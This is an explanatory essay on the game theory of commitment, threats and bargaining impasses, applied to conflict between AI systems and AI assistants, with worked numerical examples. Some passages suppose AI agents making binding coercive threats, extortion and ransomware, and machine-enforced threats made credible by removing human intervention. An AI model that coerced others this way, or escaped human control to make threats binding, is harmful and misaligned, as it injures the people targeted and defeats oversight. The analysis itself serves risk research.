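# Credible commitment and threats between AI systems: how the ability to commit can raise the costs of conflict

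## Threats, promises and what makes them credible

In game theory, a commitment is an act that removes one of an agent's future options, or attaches a penalty to it, so that the agent will do what it said. Signing a contract and burning the bridge behind one's own army are both commitments. The ability to commit helps agents whose promises others would doubt, but it equally helps agents whose threats others would ignore. A greater ability to commit can therefore raise the costs of conflict, even while it makes agreements easier to keep.

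The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

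The Effective Altruism Foundation, a non-profit, published a research agenda on conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning AI capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The agenda suggests that such systems might be fairly transparent to one another and able to modify themselves or build elaborate commitment devices. Many scholars of international relations would welcome this, since they trace wars to a lack of reliable commitments. The worry is that the ability to commit could also make threats more credible.

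### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

Schelling's example of a simple commitment is a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, the seller knows this, and he would like to pay $16,000. If he just announces that he won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

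Schelling saw a weak point in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Such a contract moves the haggling to someone else, and it binds only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little reason to give in.

The buyer's bet commits him to a fixed action, whereas a threat, as Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), commits the threatener to a response that depends on what the target does and that he would prefer to avoid when the time came. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat. If he says that he will call the police, Schelling would consider it a warning, because the landowner would want to call them anyway and is only passing on true information.

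A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and an agreement needs one whenever it leaves someone a reason to cheat. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Although no firm wants to be sued, one that lenders couldn't take to court would have trouble borrowing.

A threat usually includes a promise. As Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military power, "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a reason to stop only if stopping brings safety. Blackmailers have trouble making this kind of promise credible, since a victim who pays once has no assurance against a second demand. A device that could do nothing but make promises reliable would therefore be useful to blackmailers too.

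### A threat worked through with numbers

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes a one-shot threat game: a target gives in to a demand or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener carries out the threat or does not. Suppose that the threatener demands 4 units of some resource, and that it can do 8 units of damage to the target at a cost of 1 to itself. The payoffs, measured against a world with no threat, are these:

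| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | +4 | −4 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −1 | −8 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Once the target has refused, punishing it would lower the threatener's payoff by 1 and doing nothing would leave that payoff unchanged, so the threatener does nothing. A target that can work this out expects a payoff of 0 from refusing and −4 from giving in, so it refuses despite the threat.

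In another pair of plans, the target gives in and the threatener punishes any refusal. Giving in is the target's best response to the threatener's plan, and the threatener loses nothing by planning to punish, because the target never refuses. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if the target did refuse, the threatener would not choose to punish. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be its best choice at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The only pair of plans that meets this standard is the one in which the target refuses and the threatener does not punish.

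The middle row of the table drops out if, for example, the threatener hands the punishment over to a machine that it cannot switch off. The target then compares −4 with −8 and gives in, so the threatener gets 4 instead of 0 by giving up an option.

The threatener's loss from punishing plays no part in the target's calculation. If the threatener lost 20 by punishing instead of 1, a target facing the machine would still be choosing between −4 and −8. Schelling made this point against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who had summed up threats in the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". He drew up two payoff tables with the same order of preferences but a far larger loss for the threatener in one, and showed that a rational target who believed the threat would yield in both.

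A threat can work even if the target isn't certain that it will be carried out. If the target thinks that punishment will follow a refusal with probability *p*, it expects to lose 8*p* on average by refusing, and it gives in once *p* is above one half. If the damage rises from 8 to 80, a probability above one in twenty is enough. A threat is credible in this sense when the target believes, with good reason, that the threatener is likely enough to carry it out. A larger threat can work at a lower probability, but, as Schelling noted, people may doubt it because it is so large.

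If the game's assumptions hold, neither version leads to harm. The unbound threatener does nothing and the bound one gets its way, so binding only transfers 4 units from the target to the threatener. Harm occurs when the assumptions fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target can bear to give up, the message may never have arrived, or the target may have already bound itself to refuse. The machine then carries out the threat, and the threatener loses 1 while the target loses 8.

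The prediction that threats fail without a binding commitment also has exceptions. An agent that expects many such encounters may punish now to make its next threat believable. People also punish when it doesn't benefit them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, yet people typically refuse unfair ones. In its research agenda, the Effective Altruism Foundation treats such a refusal as equivalent to carrying out a threat. It adds that AI systems might also carry out threats that don't benefit them if they have humans in the decision loop or picked up humanlike habits from training among other agents.

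### Ways of binding oneself

Most real commitments are only partly binding. Schelling's essay describes union officials who expect management to counter a demand for $2 with $1.60. They persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would accept much less than $2. The officials can then hardly accept less, and management can see this. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A threat too drastic to be believed may become credible if it is divided into smaller steps. A government that would never cut off foreign aid altogether can reduce it a little after each misuse of funds, and the first few cuts make the threat of another believable.

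None of these methods is available to everyone, and the parties often cannot tell how firm a commitment is. Schelling thought it remarkable that there was "no simple, universal way" for persons or nations to bind themselves. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" were absolutely binding. When both sides there know what the other would accept, bargaining ends as soon as one makes a firm offer, because the other can only accept or refuse. Human societies are far from this, but AI systems that could inspect one another and rewrite themselves might come closer, and results Schelling drew from his imaginary culture would then start to apply directly.

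### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the threat game only one side has a threat to make. Often both do, and the standard model for that is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared it to the nuclear policy of his day: brinkmanship, wrote Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, was adapted from a sport of "youthful degenerates". One set of payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell, is this:

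| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. With these numbers, driving straight is better for A than swerving only if A thinks the chance that B will drive straight is below one in ten. There are two stable outcomes in which each driver makes a definite choice. In one, A swerves and B drives straight, and in the other, B swerves and A drives straight. Each driver prefers the outcome where the other swerves.

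Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see. A can no longer swerve, so B swerves and loses 1 rather than crash and lose 10. In Schelling's version, the driver speeds up until he cannot stop. Schelling explained the tactic with the "last clear chance", a doctrine from accident law. After a certain moment, only one party can still prevent the collision, and a driver commits so that this will be the other party. If both drivers throw out their wheels, neither can prevent the collision and each loses 10. The Effective Altruism Foundation uses Chicken to model the decision whether to commit to a threat.

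Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, imagine two people whose AI assistants must agree on a restaurant when one owner wants sushi and the other wants pizza. One assistant could book a table a split second sooner and insist on it. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the assistants most successful for their owners will be "those that commit the fastest and the hardest", possibly at other people's expense, and that such commitment can be a tool for coercion. Their argument is based on the structure of the game rather than on observations of assistants, and they also list ways verifiable commitments could help people cooperate. Coercion hardly matters in the choice of a restaurant. They are more worried about the case where the two owners are elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care.

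### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can also be meant either to stop someone from acting, which is deterrence, or to force them to act, which Schelling named compellence. An army that burns the bridge behind it can deter an attack, because it cannot retreat and the enemy must decide whether to advance into a fight. To drive the enemy back, the army has to commit to moving forward. In Schelling's example, soldiers do this by setting fire to the grass behind them while the wind blows towards the enemy.

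Compellence is harder than deterrence for several reasons. A deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, but a demand for action needs a deadline that suits the demand. Schelling remarked that there is no use in threatening to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. A demand to go back also raises the question of how far, unlike a demand to stop. The target also needs to believe that giving way will end the matter. An army that holds its fire while the enemy stays put demonstrates this every day, but an army demanding a retreat of one mile cannot easily show that it will not demand a second. Finally, the threatener often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target complies, so a compellent threat may do damage even when it works. Schelling cautioned against pressing the distinction too far, and a demand that someone stop what they are already doing falls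 in between. Still, a device that could strike reliably at a deadline and stop reliably on compliance would probably help compellence more than deterrence, which can work with cruder means.

### Being bound and being transparent

Writers on AI use "commitment ability" in two different senses. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, defines it as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. This definition describes transparency, and she uses a separate term, "commitment mechanisms", for the means of binding an agent, such as the discarded steering wheel. Leskelä grants that her definition departs from common usage, and chose it because it captures openness in bargaining more broadly.

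The threat game shows why the difference matters. If the threatener is perfectly transparent but not bound to its threat, the target can see that it would rather take 0 than −1, so the threat fails and transparency protects the target. A threatener that has secretly bound itself is more dangerous, because the target puts the chance of punishment below one half, refuses, and suffers the full 8. The threatener collects its 4 units only if it is bound and the target can see that it is. From here on, "commitment ability" therefore means the ability both to bind one's future conduct reliably and to get others to believe it. Even then, Leskelä notes, an honest agent could keep quiet about a process that it started earlier and that now runs separately from it, so others might read the agent correctly and still be wrong about what will happen.

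### The costs to follow

A concession transfers value from one side to the other without changing the total, as with the 4 units in the threat game. The side that concedes is still worse off, as are the people whose interests it was serving. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, with a loss of 9 units in the same example.

An impasse destroys value even when nobody inflicts harm. Suppose the house in Schelling's example is worth $20,000 to the buyer and the seller would accept $15,000. A sale would give them a surplus of $5,000 to share. But if the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller commits to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale and the surplus is lost.

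Even if no threat is ever carried out, threateners spend resources on ways to bind themselves, and targets spend resources on becoming hard to threaten. Schelling's list of defences includes sharing the risk with others in advance, as insurance does, and making oneself unreachable for messages. Both have to be in place before the threatener commits itself, because missing the message doesn't protect the target from a threat that is already binding.

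The last drawback of commitment is lost flexibility, just as a driver without a steering wheel can't swerve to avoid a pedestrian. Schelling observed that after a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, but each way of undoing it leads to a different outcome, and the threat may still be carried out while they disagree over which to choose.

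## How a binding threat raises what a powerful agent pays

The target in the threat game gave in once it put the chance of punishment above one half, and any other threat has a similar threshold. Let *d* be what the target loses by meeting the demand, *h* the threatened harm, and *p* the chance that punishment follows a refusal. A target that refuses loses *ph* on average, so one that cares only about its own expected loss gives in when *p* is at least *d*/*h*.

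### Critical risk

The economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the target's critical risk. He presented the idea in a 1959 lecture in Boston, which the RAND Corporation printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In a footnote to *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Ellsberg described the threatener's problem as getting the target's perceived risk above its critical risk. The threatener can make punishment look more likely, or it can lower the threshold by demanding less or threatening more.

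The lecture lists four ways to make a threat plausible. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational. Only binding and forfeits are commitments, but a little doubt about the threatener's sanity is enough when the critical risk is low. *The art of blackmail* (Tim Harford, InvestSMART, 2013) gives an example. In December 1958 an old woman put a glass of tap water on a bank counter and handed the teller a note threatening to throw what she said was acid. Throwing acid would only have lengthened her prison sentence, so the teller could have refused. But the money belonged to the bank, so *d* was close to zero for the teller, while *h* was very large. Even a one per cent chance of acid was too much, and the teller filled the bag.

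Researchers now write much the same rule into instructions for AI agents. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an assistant to maximise expected utility, always giving in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. Ineffective threats include bluffs, where *p* is close to zero, and threats of harm too small to justify giving in, where *h* is less than *d*. An assistant that followed this prompt would give in to anyone who could make a large enough threat believable.

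### When both sides know the harm

Suppose the threatened harm is 100 and both sides know it. If the target puts the chance of punishment at 0.02, the largest demand it will meet is 2. If the threatener then acquires a device that raises the chance to 0.9, the largest demand the target will meet rises to 90. The demand can grow because the target has better reason to believe the threat, even though the threatener has no more power to hurt than before and the target is no weaker.

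When *h* is known, a sensible threatener demands at most *ph*, and the target pays. As in the threat game, if the device is certain to work, the threat is never carried out, and the loss consists entirely of what the target concedes. An observer who counted only carried-out threats would see no conflict, however much the target was paying.

### Ransomware and AI-controlled weapons

A commitment device can also strengthen a threat by binding the threatener to undo the harm once the victim pays. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", and one of their examples is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They argue that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

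The decision rule changes here because the harm has already begun. A victim who refuses loses the data for certain, and one who pays gets them back only with probability *r*. If the data are worth 100, paying is worthwhile up to a ransom of 100*r*. A hacker who victims think has a 30% chance of returning the data can charge up to 30, and a binding promise that works nine times in ten raises that limit to 90. More generally, complying is worthwhile when the demand is less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability that complying brings. A commitment to punish refusal makes that reduction larger, and so does a commitment to spare those who comply.

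Hammond and colleagues also suggest that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if actors could make credible threats that depend on complicated demands. A tripwire can detect someone crossing a line, but not whether a government has withdrawn its advisers and stopped paying a militia. A human officer could judge that, but might relent. A machine that could judge compliance and could not relent would allow binding threats over such demands. They point out that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives threateners a reason to remove the human. They argue from incentives and present this as a possibility, not an observation.

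### When only the target knows the harm

Threateners often don't know how much they can hurt their target. A hacker, for example, may not know whether the victim has backups. Some targets will then refuse a demand that others would meet, and a binding device will ensure that the threat is carried out against those who refuse.

A simple example with made-up numbers gives an idea of the size of the losses. The harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the target knows the figure. The threatener loses 5 by making a threat and another 10 by carrying it out. Both sides know *p*, the chance that the device punishes a refusal.

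The target refuses when *ph* is less than *d*, which means when *h* is below *d*/*p*. Since all values of *h* up to 100 are equally likely, the share of targets that refuse is *d*/(100*p*). The threatener collects *d* from the rest, pays 10 whenever the device punishes someone, and has already paid 5. Its expected gain is

*d*(1 − *d*/(100*p*)) − 10*p* × *d*/(100*p*) − 5 = 0.9*d* − *d*²/(100*p*) − 5.

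This is largest when *d* = 45*p*. At that demand 45% of targets refuse, and the threatener's expected gain is 20.25*p* − 5. The gain is negative while *p* is below about 0.25, so a threatener with a less reliable device makes no threats. Above that level the average results per threat are these:

| Chance of punishment | Demand | Threats carried out | Target pays | Harm to target | Threatener's net gain | Loss to both together |
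|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no threat | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 22.5% | 12.38 | 5.06 | 5.13 | 12.31 |
| 0.9 | 40.5 | 40.5% | 22.28 | 9.11 | 13.23 | 18.16 |
| 1 | 45 | 45% | 24.75 | 10.13 | 15.25 | 19.63 |

At *p* = 0.9, the target loses 31.39 on average, of which 22.28 is payment and 9.11 is harm. The threatener receives the 22.28 but spends 5 on making the threat and 4.05 on punishing, so it gains 13.23. The target therefore loses about 2.4 units for every unit the threatener gains.

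The share of targets that refuses stays at 45% as the device becomes more reliable because the threatener raises its demand in step with *p*. If it kept the demand at 20, better reliability would reduce the harm. The device would punish 20% of targets at either *p* = 0.5 or *p* = 0.9, but the average harm per threat would fall from 4 to 2.2 because only targets that would lose little from the punishment would still refuse. The rise in harm in the table depends on the threatener being free to raise its demand.

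This also depends on how much the threatener knows. If it learns that the harm lies between 60 and 100, its best demand at *p* = 0.9 is 54. Every target prefers to pay that, so the device punishes no one. AI systems that could read one another well enough to estimate the harm might therefore carry out fewer threats, but the targets would still pay.

### Threats in the background of a settlement

So far the threatener has made a demand and the target has accepted or refused it. Often the two sides negotiate instead, and a threat affects the terms without anyone presenting it as an ultimatum. The mathematician John Nash extended his theory of bargaining to such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail, and the two then bargain knowing both threats. Nash had already described two ways to derive a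 solution in a 1950 RAND paper with the same title, one from general properties that a solution should have and the other from a model of the negotiation.

When two sides are dividing money that both value equally, Nash's solution gives each what it would have if the talks failed, plus half of their joint gain from agreeing. Suppose two agents can earn 100 together and nothing apart. Without threats, each gets 50. Now suppose the weaker agent binds itself to do 40 units of damage to the stronger one if the talks fail, at a cost of 10 to itself. Failure would leave the weaker agent at −10 and the stronger at −40, so agreement is worth 150 more than failure. Each gets 75 on top of its failure payoff, which gives the weaker agent 65 and the stronger one 35. The stronger agent ends up with 15 less than it would have without the threat, even though the threat is not carried out.

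The threatener's own loss matters here, although it didn't matter to a target facing the machine in the threat game. If the weaker agent also lost 40 from the damage, the split would return to 50 each. A threat improves the threatener's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion feasible, includes the same condition.

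In Nash's model, strength can also help. If the stronger agent binds itself to do 60 units of damage in return, at a loss of 5 to itself, failure to agree would leave the weaker agent at −70 and the stronger at −45. The weaker agent's share drops to 37.5 and the stronger one's rises to 62.5. But superior force is of little use when the weaker agent owns little that can be destroyed. If the same effort can do it only 10 units of damage, the weaker agent gets 62.5 and the stronger gets 37.5.

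The Effective Altruism Foundation lists Nash's paper among analyses that assume credible commitment is possible. Without that assumption, the threats in the example would not be credible. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) gave Nash's solution a firmer foundation and extended it to parties who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. They found that enforcing threats was much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. A new commitment device would probably make the most difference between strangers who expect to meet only once.

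### Why power may not protect the target

A powerful agent may be vulnerable to binding threats even if it can retaliate with more force than anyone can use against it. The argument has three premises: the ability to commit will spread to weaker parties, a powerful agent has more to lose than they do, and a binding device can survive retaliation against its owner. If these hold, the powerful agent will face threats that it can't eliminate by force, and will have to make concessions, suffer harm or spend resources on defence.

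### The spread of commitment ability

Gabriel and colleagues expect assistants from many providers to compete in an "arms race" over the commitments they can make and keep. In a hopeful discussion of equality, they also point out that firms can supply AI assistants to many people without running short of natural resources, because assistants are an information technology. Their example is search engines, where billionaires and people on median wages use the same ones. The same reasoning would apply to the ability to commit if it came as a feature of widely available software.

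The weaker party needs some means of doing harm as well as the ability to commit. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyber-attack faster than cyber-defence, coercion could become easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. The targets could be people, whose secrets AI surveillance might uncover, or AI systems acting for people, which a hacker could deprive of resources. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that nine nuclear-armed countries have more opportunities for blackmail than two.

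A powerful agent would have the same commitment devices as its weaker rivals, and probably better ones. It could bind itself first, for example by ruling out concessions. Hammond and colleagues note that the ability to commit, if used carefully, generally makes an agent strictly more powerful. However, a commitment to refuse deters only threateners who learn of it before they bind themselves. An agent may be able to inform a single rival in time, but if strangers could threaten it from anywhere, it would have to inform all of them.

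The powerful agent could also police the others, and here the objection is stronger. A high enough cost of punishing can deter the threatener from making the threat. If guaranteed retaliation raised that cost from 10 to 50 in the private-information example, threats would be worth making only above *p* = 0.8. At a cost of 60, no threat would be worth making even with a perfect device. A penalty for the threat itself has a similar effect. Once making a threat costs more than 20.25, threats are unprofitable at any level of reliability.

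Ordinary blackmail seems to be rare for a similar reason. According to InvestSMART, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner observed that a victim who isn't a criminal can threaten to go to the police. Once the secret is out, the victim has nothing to lose by reporting the crime, so a blackmailer who carries out the threat faces prison.

Policing works only against threateners whom the police can identify and who have something to lose. The powerful agent's threat to retaliate must also be credible, which is difficult because retaliating leaves the agent worse off and comes too late to prevent the harm. Great strength doesn't guarantee obedience either. Ellsberg, who took part in American decisions on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the escalation in Vietnam in 1964–65, asked why pressure had worked against the Soviet Union but failed against North Vietnam, a small agricultural country.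 He answered that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's, that the risk it perceived was much lower, and that the United States could do little to change either. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles without endangering their regime or society, and many American officials wrongly thought that North Vietnam had similarly little at stake. They had misjudged *d* rather than *h*, but as in the private-information example, the target refused and the threatener punished it.

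### Having more to lose

If the harm can be anything up to 1,000 and the rest of the private-information example stays the same, threats become worth making once *p* passes about 0.02 instead of 0.25. At *p* = 0.9, the best demand is about 446 instead of 40.5. Threateners whose devices are too unreliable to use against a smaller target would find the larger one worth threatening.

A powerful agent may also have a lower critical risk for any given sum. A payment that would ruin a small firm may hardly matter to a large one, so the large firm is in a similar position to the bank teller.

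Both points assume that the threatener can reach what the powerful agent values. A hacker who can lock a single server does no more damage to a large company than to a small one with the same server. Large agents can also keep spare copies of what they need and spread out their assets. If these precautions halved every possible harm in the original example, to at most 50, threats would be worth making only when *p* exceeded 0.625.

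Being able to survive harm doesn't make the harm smaller. An agent with 10,000 units that loses 100 is still 100 worse off, so it would still rather concede 40 than suffer the loss. It can refuse and absorb the harm, but then it loses 100 units to avoid conceding 40.

The better reason for a large agent to refuse is that it expects more demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of an extortionist who demands $10,000, where giving in may cost far more than that if it encourages others. Suppose that each payment of 40 brings another demand of the same size with a probability of one half, and that the target would keep paying. The expected cost of giving in is then 80, so if the threatened harm is 100, the target's critical risk rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

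The threatener may also care about its reputation. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist. By punishing that one, the extorter carries out a single threat and gets the other nineteen to comply. A powerful agent that refuses in order to discourage future threateners could face an extorter who punishes in order to impress future targets. Each then has a reason to accept a loss in this encounter, and the one-off decision rule leaves that reason out.

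### Striking first at the device

Retaliating against the owner may not stop a punishment that no longer depends on the owner. For example, if a program acts unless it receives a regular signal, destroying the sender would not stop it. The powerful agent would have to disable the program itself, ideally before the owner makes any demand.

To do that, it must first find the device. Ellsberg recalled that after the missile crisis, the United States counted about a third more missiles leaving Cuba than its reconnaissance had spotted there, so even accurate bombing would have missed some. A program copied onto many machines would probably be harder to find than a missile.

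The ability to strike first also affects what weaker parties do. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) also applies critical risk to this problem, where it means the chance of being attacked at which a party would be indifferent between waiting and attacking first. Suppose a weaker agent would lose nothing under peace, 60 by attacking first, and 80 by being attacked first. Its critical risk is 60/80, or 0.75, so it waits unless it is fairly sure that an attack is coming. If its powerful rival then acquires a weapon that would raise the loss from being attacked to 200, the critical risk falls to 60/200, or 0.3. The weaker agent would now attack on much less evidence. It would also have more reason to build a device that could survive a first strike.

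A powerful agent could try to calm such fears by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could send costly signals of its intentions, or it could offer "foreclosure guarantees", actions after which trampling them would be difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee would give up some of the ability to strike first, so an agent that relied on a first strike to protect itself from binding threats would weaken its own defence by offering one.

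### Paying for defence

Banks responded to robbers whose weapons might not have been real by installing alarms, cameras and locks that their staff could not override. A teller who can't open the safe can't give in, and a robber who knows this has less reason to try. The banks lost less to robbers, but they had to buy the equipment.

Both sides can increase this kind of spending. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study agents who make costly and irreversible investments in "guns", which may improve what each would get if talks failed but reduce what there is to share. Suppose each agent in the negotiation over 100 units spends 10 of them on threats, and the threats cancel out. They still split the remaining units equally, but there are only 80, so each gets 40 instead of 50.

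In the private-information example with *p* = 0.9, a target that expected a single threat, and did not yet know how badly it could be hurt, would pay up to 31.39 for complete protection. If protection cost 30, the target would buy it and the threatener would get nothing. The target would gain only 1.39, and the 30 spent on defence would exceed the 18.16 that the two sides would have lost together if the threat had gone ahead.

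## When both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands

A target that protects itself with its own commitment, as the banks did with their locks, risks an impasse if the other side is already bound. Schelling described how this could happen by accident in his "cross my heart" culture if its members bargained by letter. A commitment takes effect when the writer signs, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The house buyer and the seller might sign incompatible limits on the same morning, and when the letters arrive, neither can give way.

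Governments run the same risk when they stir up public opinion before a conference so that any concession will look like appeasement. Schelling noted that if both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret, since a negotiator can stake their reputation on a demand only if others are watching.

Schelling did not calculate how often such impasses should occur. Economists who later modeled them got answers ranging from never to almost always, mostly because they made different assumptions about how commitments fail.

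### Crawford's model

The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates it in slightly simpler form. Two players simultaneously announce how much they demand of a surplus of 1. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each player privately learns its penalty for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or concedes. With probability *q*, the penalty is larger than the whole surplus, so the player won't back down. Otherwise there is no penalty.

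If each player has a probability *q* = 0.4 of being stuck with its demand, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 0.7, hoping to be stuck while the other is free to concede. With probability *q*², or 16%, both are stuck and lose everything. Dutta shows that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every *q* between 0 and 1, and that if *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

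The reason is easiest to see in a variant where both costs become public after the demands. Suppose both players were going to demand half, but one demands nearly everything instead. With probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, it alone is stuck and gains almost 0.5. With probability 0.16, both are stuck and it loses 0.5. In the remaining cases, it can still get its half by conceding. The player gains on average by demanding more, so the even split is not stable.

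At *q* = 0.9, the same gamble would win with probability 0.09 and lose with probability 0.81, so an even split can last. In Crawford's model, then, the two sides can still agree when commitment is very reliable. This would be reassuring for AI systems with good commitment devices, but it depends on commitment being free.

### Why a small cost makes things worse

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, assumed that an attempt to commit costs a small amount *c* and succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the demand. They found that if *q* is below 1, the only outcome that survives iterated strict dominance is that both sides try to bind themselves to taking the whole surplus, and they reach an impasse with probability *q*².

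One action strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other side does. A rational player never uses a dominated action, so an analyst can remove dominated actions, then any that become dominated as a result, and repeat until none are left. The resulting prediction is strong because players don't need to guess which of several equilibria the other side has in mind.

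Suppose the two sides would split the surplus evenly if neither were bound. Paying to commit to half or less is a waste. If the other side is unbound, a side would get half anyway. If the other side has bound itself to more than half, an unbound side can still take what is left, but a side bound to half gets nothing. This rules out the peaceful outcome of Crawford's model, in which both sides commit to half, because each would rather save the money once commitment has a cost.

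The remaining choices are to stay unbound or to demand more than half. Any two demands above half are incompatible, so a player that makes one gets nothing against a bound opponent, whether it demanded 0.51 or 1. If the opponent is unbound, the player gets whatever it demanded. A player that binds itself therefore does best to demand everything.

That leaves two actions, attempting to commit to the whole surplus and staying unbound. If both sides attempt, one player gets 1 when only its own attempt succeeds, one half when both attempts fail, and nothing otherwise. It expects

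*q*(1 − *q*) × 1 + (1 − *q*)² × ½ − *c* = (1 − *q*²)/2 − *c*.

If a player stays unbound while the other attempts to bind itself, it gets half when the attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, so it expects (1 − *q*)/2. Attempting too would give it *q*(1 − *q*)/2 − *c* more. Against an opponent who stays unbound, attempting gives an even larger gain of *q*/2 − *c*. So whenever *c* is below *q*(1 − *q*)/2, each player does better by attempting, whatever the other does, and both attempt.

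| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of impasse | Each side expects, before the cost of attempting | Attempting is dominant if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.495 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Each side would have received 0.5 if neither had tried to commit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently. Raising the reliability of both devices from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the two sides' combined expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.19. Neither side benefits from the more reliable devices, but each would do even worse by leaving its own unused while the other has one.

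Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a chapter of Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's *Bargaining*, writes that almost perfect commitment power seems as unlikely as perfect commitment power. That is surely right for union leaders and diplomats, so human negotiators belong in the upper rows of the table. Software whose commitments failed one time in a hundred would belong in the bottom row.

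The last column suggests that a charge on each attempt would be a limited remedy. At *q* = 0.9, a charge of 0.05 would be enough to deter a player that was sure the other side was attempting, but not one that expected the other to hold back, so the game would turn into Chicken. To deter every attempt, the charge would have to exceed *q*/2, which is 0.45, or nearly half of what the two sides are bargaining over.

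### What a strong bargaining position is worth

Any other division can replace the even split. Suppose that if neither side were bound, a powerful agent would get 0.8 and a weaker one 0.2. If both attempt to commit at *q* = 0.5, the powerful agent expects 0.45 and the weaker one 0.30, before costs. The weaker agent does better than it would without commitment devices, while the powerful one loses almost half its share. At *q* = 0.9 they expect 0.098 and 0.092. Both are now worse off than without commitment devices, and the powerful agent's advantage has almost disappeared because it only matters when both attempts fail, which happens one time in a hundred.

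The powerful agent also has less reason to bind itself, since it can add only 0.2 to what it would get anyway. At *q* = 0.9, when the opponent is also attempting to bind itself, an attempt is worth 0.018 to the powerful agent and 0.072 to the weaker one. If making an attempt reduces an agent's payoff by 0.05, the weaker agent will attempt and the powerful one will not. The powerful agent then expects 0.08, and the weaker one expects 0.87 after the reduction. The economist Frederik Zeuthen made a similar argument in 1930. As Miettinen recounts it, the party with less to lose from conflict and more to win from getting its way will be more willing to insist.

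These figures are for two sides that have the same commitment device on the same terms. A powerful agent would do better if it had a better device or could visibly bind itself first.

### Commitments that never fail

The table's trend toward certain impasse does not extend to a perfectly reliable device, because the players' incentives change when *q* is exactly 1. Against an opponent whose attempt might fail, a player attempts in the hope of being the only one bound. If the opponent's attempt cannot fail, a player that is sure the other will attempt should stay unbound and save the cost of attempting.

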